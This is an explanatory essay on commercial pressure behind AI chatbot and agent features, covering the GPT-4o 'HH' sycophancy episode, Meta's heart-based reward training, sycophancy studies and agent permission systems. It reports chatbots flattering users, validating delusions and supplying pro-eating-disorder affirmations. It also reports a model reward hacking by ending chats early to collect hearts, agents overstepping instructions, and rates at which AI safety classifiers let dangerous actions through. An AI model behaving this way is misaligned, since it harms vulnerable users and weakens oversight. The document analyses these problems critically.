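# Can safety advocacy counter the competitive pressure on AI developers to ship features that users reward?

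## Competing developers, the features in dispute and the people who object

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, mostly as chatbots and as building blocks for other companies' software. Before releasing a new version of its chatbot, a developer usually runs an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares how the users behave. It also asks its own staff to talk with the new model and judge it. Sometimes users prefer the new version but the reviewers distrust it. The company then has to choose whether to release it, knowing that its competitors face the same choice. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that test users liked, although OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off".

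The problem in that case was flattery, but the same conflict comes up over artificial companions and software that acts without asking. All of these are user-rewarded features, meaning product behaviours that raise ratings, use or sales, whether or not they benefit users or anyone else. People who object to such a feature are asking a company to give up something whose value it can measure in money.

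### Where the money comes from

A small group of companies, called frontier developers, trains the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini). They compete with Meta and xAI, also in the United States, and with DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China.

OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, sales to large organisations, usage-based fees from programmers, and advertising. Subscriptions from businesses and individuals bring in the most, according to B.T.'s *OpenAI runder milepæl for salg af reklamer* (2026), and only people on the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan see advertisements. Advertising revenue is still small but growing quickly. It reached a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2026, less than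 200 days after launch. OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These "run rates" extend a recent period's sales over twelve months, so one good shopping day inflates them. The $3 billion rate is still only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year in November.

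Anthropic sells no advertising. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, traced it to subscriptions and metered usage, where customers pay for the amount of work the model does. PitchBook (2026) put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%. The company has a small presence among ordinary consumers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Google, which has one of the world's largest advertising businesses, also owns a stake in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models, as does Amazon, so some of these rivals profit from each other's growth.

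All of these sources reward use, though not the same kind. The more often a free user comes back, the more advertisements OpenAI can show. A subscriber pays the same however often she opens the app, but she can cancel, and people tend to cancel what they have stopped using. PitchBook calls this kind of retention "behavioral rather than contractual". Daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation.

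The link is more direct for metered customers, because each additional task adds to the bill. PitchBook conservatively estimated Anthropic's "net revenue retention" at 140%, meaning that customers who spent $100 in one year would spend $140 in the next. A model that works alone for hours uses far more metered computing than one that answers a question, so Anthropic earns more when customers hand over longer jobs. But customers push back on cost. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and a chief executive called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential".

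### A contest for users and a contest for capability

AI developers compete in two ways that arguments about AI safety often treat as one. They compete for users through product features such as tone, memory, price and how much the software will do unasked. They also compete to train the most capable model first, which depends on speed of development. A company can do well in one contest and badly in the other. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of OpenAI's latest model and preferred a rival's for programming, but praised its skill at operating a computer as "nuts".

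Users bring in revenue. That revenue, and the prospect of more, attracts investment, which pays for the computing power developers need to train the next model. A better model then attracts more users. In autumn 2026, this loop worked against OpenAI. Forlini, drawing on other outlets' reports, writes that the company's revenue stayed flat for two months and ended about 20% below its expectations, partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. Meanwhile, Google's newest model was gaining users. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that, according to insiders, the immediate cause of the flat revenue was that existing customers had not increased their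 spending.

Most of this rests on anonymous sources and on OpenAI's own unusual accounting measures. The loop is also slow. A source told Forlini that OpenAI still had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and a company with that much money does not lose its place at the frontier over one disliked release. The evidence does not show that a developer must ship every popular feature to keep up in research.

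Developers still face this pressure because they have promised to buy computing power years ahead. By Rijo's count, Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion, nearly six years of revenue at its second-quarter 2026 pace. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. (An S-1 is the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

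Researchers use the term race dynamics for a situation in which each competitor accepts more risk than it would choose alone, for fear of losing ground to the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it as a "risk amplifier", meaning that it creates no new danger but makes other dangers more likely and worse by pushing companies to deploy systems before testing them properly. This can happen both in the contest for users and in the contest to advance capabilities, but objectors ask developers to give up quite different things in each. A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose some users, but its researchers can continue at full speed. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, would require it to give up ground in the research itself. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position as accepting embedded evaluators (independent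 reviewers with continuing, employee-like access) even if other developers don't, but carrying out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry does the same.

### Two families of disputed features

The emotional family includes flattery, companionship, erotica and memory of personal details.

- Flattery makes a conversation pleasant and encourages people to go on with their projects. Researchers call the harmful form sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the cost of accuracy or of their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* warns of bad advice on health, law and money, and of chatbots that feed a user's delusions.
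- A companion chatbot, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, offers company at any hour. The fear is that lonely users come to depend on it and withdraw from other people.
- Erotica gives adults something that many of them want and can already find elsewhere. Critics worry that children will get past the age checks, and that sexual content will deepen an attachment to a product.
- Memory spares users from explaining themselves again each time. It also leaves a company holding intimate information, and OpenAI has found that it sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

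The evidence about harm is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the findings on companions and mental health as mixed. Specialist chatbots bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression. The report also describes a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models scored about as well as the others on standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

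The autonomous family consists of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software, websites or other tools. The main issue is how broad an agent's permissions are, such as whether it can read all of someone's email, spend money or change files without asking. Broad permissions save users time, since an agent that asks about every step is little help. Researchers fear that an agent will make a costly or irreversible mistake, or do something that nobody authorised, before a person notices. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic wants to offer millions of autonomous collaborators that work on assignments for weeks. In the same filing, the company gives investors a similar warning, that human reviewers may not keep up and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it.

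### Why not let users decide?

Many people think this pressure doesn't need countering. Adults choose their own friends, novels and pornography, and it is not obvious why a software company's safety staff should overrule them about a chatbot's manner. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit them all, which is an argument for more choice and against one approved tone. Bengio and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, note that people hand work to AI because it is practical, and that forcing them to do without it would limit the benefits.

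Competition also produces undisputed improvements. Anthropic, under pressure over its prices, told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% from the previous model (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Users also reject some bad features on their own. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Fortune quoted during the GPT-4o episode, guessed that flattering answers win a side-by-side comparison, but that "when the flattery is ubiquitous, it's too much and users hate it". If Piper is right, market pressure was already correcting the mistake.

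That correction depends on users noticing the fault and minding it. Many noticed that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote, but a man whose chatbot agrees with his suspicion that his neighbours are spying on him may notice nothing wrong and rate the conversation highly.

Users' choices also don't reflect the interests of people who aren't users. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people depicted in AI-generated sexual images without their consent, so companies don't pay for all the damage their products do and have too little reason to prevent it. Their incentive is weaker still when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition adds to the problem because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Several developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures,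 but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether these work in the long run.

The market-failure argument applies better to AI agents than to companion chatbots. An agent that damages a stranger's computer system harms someone who had no say in its use. With a companion chatbot, the person at risk is usually the customer, so the case for intervening has to rest on the user being a child or ill, or on the company knowing things about the product's effects that the user does not. Safety advocates who use the third-party argument against every popular feature will lose some of these disputes, probably rightly.

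### The people who object, and what they could achieve

Safety advocacy is any attempt by people inside or outside a company to make the company or its government put safety ahead of a competitive gain. It starts with internal review, where staff test a model and can argue against releasing it. Employees who lose that argument sometimes resign, and the company then loses their skills and, if they speak publicly, some of its reputation. Outsiders run public campaigns aimed at customers and voters, or lobby legislators for rules that bind every developer. People who believe a product has harmed them or a relative can sue.

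Company law allows managers to listen to objections. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The directors may accept a lower profit for the sake of safety, but nothing obliges them to do so over any particular feature. Mowshowitz judges the trust to be "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

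Advocates could "counter" the pressure in three senses. They may stop a feature, so that the company never ships it or, as with the GPT-4o update, withdraws it. They may only delay it, which helps a lot if the company uses the extra months for testing but very little if it just waits for the complaints to die down. Or they may get the company to ship a safer version, such as an agent that still books the flight but asks before it pays. All of these can happen at one company while its rivals carry on as before. If the users who wanted the feature then move to a rival, the cautious company loses business without making the public any safer.

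Changing the incentive for everyone is the more ambitious goal. A law, a court ruling or an agreement among rivals can discourage every developer from releasing the risky version, so that none of them loses customers by being careful. An employee with a good argument can sometimes get one release postponed in an afternoon, but changing the whole industry takes longer and requires people outside the company to act.

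## How users' approval shapes what a chatbot becomes

A language model's manner develops over several stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, in reinforcement learning, the model answers practice prompts, software gives each answer a score (the reward signal), and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Users' opinions can affect this score, and the company draws on them again when it tests the finished model on some of its customers.

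### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

After the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI described its training process in unusual detail. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a candidate model. The reward draws on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal largely determines how the chatbot behaves.

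Users can't rate every practice answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Meta's version is the best documented. Users of its chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, or "Love" reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples to train a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. Across ten past versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users actually gave. A single thumbs-up or heart changes nothing by itself. It is one of many examples from which the reward model learns a general pattern, which it then applies to answers that no user has seen.

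Reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, also learn people's taste for agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human judges and found that the models favored jargon and vague statements more than the judges did, but preferred agreeable answers about as often.

How much this matters depends on the weight. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.7 on the main reward, which covers things like accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

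honest: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins once 0.7w is greater than 0.2, which means once w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.655 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Suppose two teams each propose a change that adds 0.15 to the weight on approval. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so each passes its own test, but together they put the flattering answer ahead. The threshold also falls when the main reward barely separates the two answers, which is likely for questions that have no checkable answer, such as whether a poem is any good. If the flattering answer scored 0.65 on the main reward instead of 0.5, any weight above 1/11 (about 0.09) would put it ahead.

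At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts from users, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version got 28% more. Average helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores fell too. The replies became bubblier, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

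The heavily weighted version also began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to end conversations early. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to represent. Han and colleagues wrote that such "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how much weight they could give hearts. The needless goodbyes were obvious, but flattery is harder to catch because it doesn't look like a malfunction.

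OpenAI runs a series of checks on each candidate model. Automated "offline" tests measure skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff then talk with the model, which the company calls a vibe check. Separate safety tests mostly measure whether the model would help malicious users and how it handles subjects like suicide. In spring 2025, OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Finally, the company gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use before deciding whether to launch.

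An A/B test of this kind is a poor safeguard against flattery because it measures much the same thing that the training has just increased. A model trained to win users' approval will therefore tend to pass.

### The update called HH

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the next update to GPT-4o, and they gave some users the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

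Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH. A member of the team said that it felt off. It tried too hard to prolong conversations and validated people extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though the team's complaint about excessive validation describes sycophancy whether or not anyone used that word.

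OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. So the people deciding whether to launch had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few experts, and they went with the numbers. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, when Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes two other exchanges. In one, a user remarked that the chatbot had become sycophantic, and it complimented their self-awareness. In the other, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been validating doubts,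 fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Teams investigating the cause concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI said publicly that the update had added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It said that this signal, together with changes to memory and data freshness that had each looked beneficial alone, had weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it has not published the weights.

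The version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman admitted this when he wrote that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It had withdrawn the most sycophantic version because of the complaints, but hundreds of millions of people went on using a less sycophantic one.

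Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users in a sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people if the rate held across all users. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

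OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model was a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, published as the rollback was finishing, OpenAI had already said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several default personalities.

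GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, OpenAI published new tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental health conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users hated GPT-5, saying it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By October, the head of ChatGPT had told staff, in a message headed "Code Orange", that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

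### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026; preprint 2025). The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of test cases was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time, on average. Across all the test cases, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

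The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where people who read an agreeable reply rated themselves 43% and 62% more in the right and were 21% and 28% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read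 an agreeable one.

People also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Making the tone warmer or more machine-like did not change the replies' effect on how people judged the dispute, and neither did telling them whether the advice came from a person or an AI. A company that only made the tone less effusive would therefore probably leave the harmful part, the endorsement, in place.

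These results measure what people say they would do after one session. The researchers compared a chatbot that endorses the user with one that disapproves. They had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as support, so the results don't show how either chatbot compares with getting no advice. Most people would rather hear that they were right about a quarrel than that they were wrong, but the experiments don't establish that they want as much flattery as possible.

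*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no sign that users prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to no chatbot. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is statistically weak, but they suggest that users don't want ever more flattery.

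The study also found that using the chatbot moved the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Extra sycophancy cancelled the convergence but did not push people further apart than if they had used no chatbot.

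The two studies can both be right, because they covered different situations, investing money and having wronged a friend, and made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with a more flattering one, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be near the level of validation that users like best. If so, competition does not drive flattery steadily upwards. But a developer that went well below that level, as safety advocates want, would still be at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is unknown because Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less flattering chatbot.

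Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that the model might weaken a user's own judgment about facts, values or decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A developer that trained its model on those ratings would encourage more such conversations.

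### Public votes as a second source of pressure

Developers also compete on public leaderboards. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine the models' ranking, and a high rank is good publicity. A developer can use the votes to select for popularity without training on them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an investigation by Singh and colleagues, who found that some providers had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. If voters lean even slightly towards agreeable answers, the winner among many variants will tend to be an agreeable one.

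Chatbot Arena voters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues graded the answers in thousands of votes for how far each validated the user. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. Part of that gap is harmless, because people who make a true statement deserve agreement. But when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap widened to 23.4 points. In an older collection of votes from paid workers, which Anthropic released in 2022, the overall gap was larger, at 10.6 points, but the gap for invalid moral or personal claims was only 3.4 points.

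The preference almost vanished in a third collection, Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers for a project designed to study differences in values. The overall gap was 1.5 points, and on invalid moral claims the annotators slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. The examples, people and instructions all differed from those in the other collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. Still, it suggests that people's preference for flattery depends partly on how a company asks them to choose. Someone voting for the answer they like better may judge differently from someone asked to think about values.

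Approval data may also get more blame for sycophancy than it deserves. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies the makers had published from each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On a test of social flattery, for example, scores rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

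Yang and colleagues argue that developers' decisions may be more to blame than users' tastes, because developers choose the examples for fine-tuning. The argument seems right but limited, since none of the three models learned from the live thumbs-up data of a mass-market product, which the HH update added. A company that says its users demanded a flattering chatbot should be able to show how flattering the model was before it was trained on user feedback.

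AI graders can also add to the problem. Developers increasingly use one model to score another's answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values that sound good, such as empathy and supportiveness, but were likely to make an automated grader favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model on the grader's scores, without any user votes. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the criteria stressed such a value than when they played it down.

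### Approval today and satisfaction later

HH did well with test users but badly in public. In the A/B test, the company averaged the reactions of a small sample of users, while the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users". If most testers liked HH a little and a minority loathed it, the average would have hidden that minority. Repetition probably mattered too, since a compliment that pleases someone once becomes irritating when repeated. HH was the default for only about three days, so nobody knows whether users would have kept coming back daily at the higher rate.

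People therefore often reward agreement when they judge a single answer or conversation, particularly one about themselves. Whether they reward it over months is an open question. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult to carry out. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later, but caution that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder for a reward model to predict than a heart. Retention is also a flawed measure of satisfaction, because people return to things that are bad for them.

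OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied that last possibility in two linked projects before the HH episode. For the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users, including 1,743 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most people used the chatbot for fairly neutral or practical purposes, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so these proportions may not hold for users in general.

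In the second project, an experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between the groups to the voice or the topic, but those differences were small. After adjusting for time spent, voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, by roughly a tenth of a point or less on scales of four or five points. However, adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect, because the engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text).

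The finding that drew most attention was that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group, but everyone had a chatbot, so the season could explain these changes as well as ChatGPT could.

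The correlation is troubling for a company that uses usage to guide its decisions, whether heavy use causes users' problems or results from them. The heaviest users look like the company's greatest successes, but on average they were doing worst. A product manager who sees more users returning each day can't tell from that number whether the chatbot has become more useful or some customers have become more dependent. OpenAI had these results in March 2025, a month before it launched HH partly because more users were returning each day.

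### How flattering the models of 2026 are

Modern chatbots have been sycophantic from the start. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that they praised the same argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. Three years later, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024.

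The flat trend is mixed news for safety advocates. Competition for users has not made chatbots steadily more flattering, as some feared, and companies could easily build far more sycophantic models than they sell. But two years of research, bad publicity and promises have not reduced ordinary sycophancy either. The measure covers advice on everyday and economic choices, so it would not reflect progress in rarer and more dangerous conversations, such as those in which GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

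Results from developers' own tests look better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Any developer that trains against flattery risks producing such replies, which give users a good reason to switch to another chatbot.

Personalisation can undo some of the progress. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without background about the person asking. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when a different person was now asking. Long stretches of impersonal analysis slightly lowered it. Users like a chatbot that remembers them, so a developer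 that has trained a franker model may bring back some of the flattery by adding a feature they want.

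## Agents that act with fewer checks

A flattering chatbot does harm mainly through the person who believes it, but an agent can delete files or send messages by itself. Developers therefore first made their agents ask for permission before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before every file change and every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this default was safe but prevented users from leaving the agent to do a large task unattended.

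Each request for approval takes a little of the user's attention, and the agent waits until the user answers. People respond by usually approving the request. Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are for routine commands that even an attentive reviewer would approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working on mock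 projects and had little to lose, so programmers guarding their own files may do better. But the low stakes don't explain why refusals fell as the session went on. That decline looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many.

### Users who switch the questions off

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both have a setting that turns off all permission requests. Anthropic named its version "dangerously skip permissions". It found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. Nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had also written standing permissions, almost all of them broad enough to let the agent run practically any code.

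OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger, showed in early 2026 that this demand went beyond the big developers' customers. It ran on the user's own computer, took instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and could read files, run commands and handle email. Security researchers, including a team at Cisco, warned that malicious add-ons could use this access to harm the owner. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and in February Sam Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI to work on personal agents.

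Developers' own writing about their customers is clearer evidence that demand influenced them than GitHub stars or the hiring of a programmer. A star is only a bookmark, and a company can hire a programmer without copying his product's permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex's restrictions frustrated users and often made long unattended sessions impossible. Some users switched to "Full Access", which removes the software-enforced restrictions, and others approved commands they didn't understand. OpenAI could either keep a strict default that many people would turn off or build something they would leave on.

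### Software that answers the requests

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't, for example, reach the internet. OpenAI chose to have a second AI agent review Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. The second agent considers what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do, then approves or refuses. OpenAI stresses in its documentation that this changes who reviews the request but doesn't widen Codex's permissions.

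Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. In four of those cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Overall, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than before.

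Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, allows harmless actions such as reading files without a check and sends riskier ones to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to a person.

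The second stage makes auto mode more convenient and somewhat less safe. In Anthropic's pre-launch tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. These last two percentages are rough because the test used only 52 dangerous actions, taken from real sessions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

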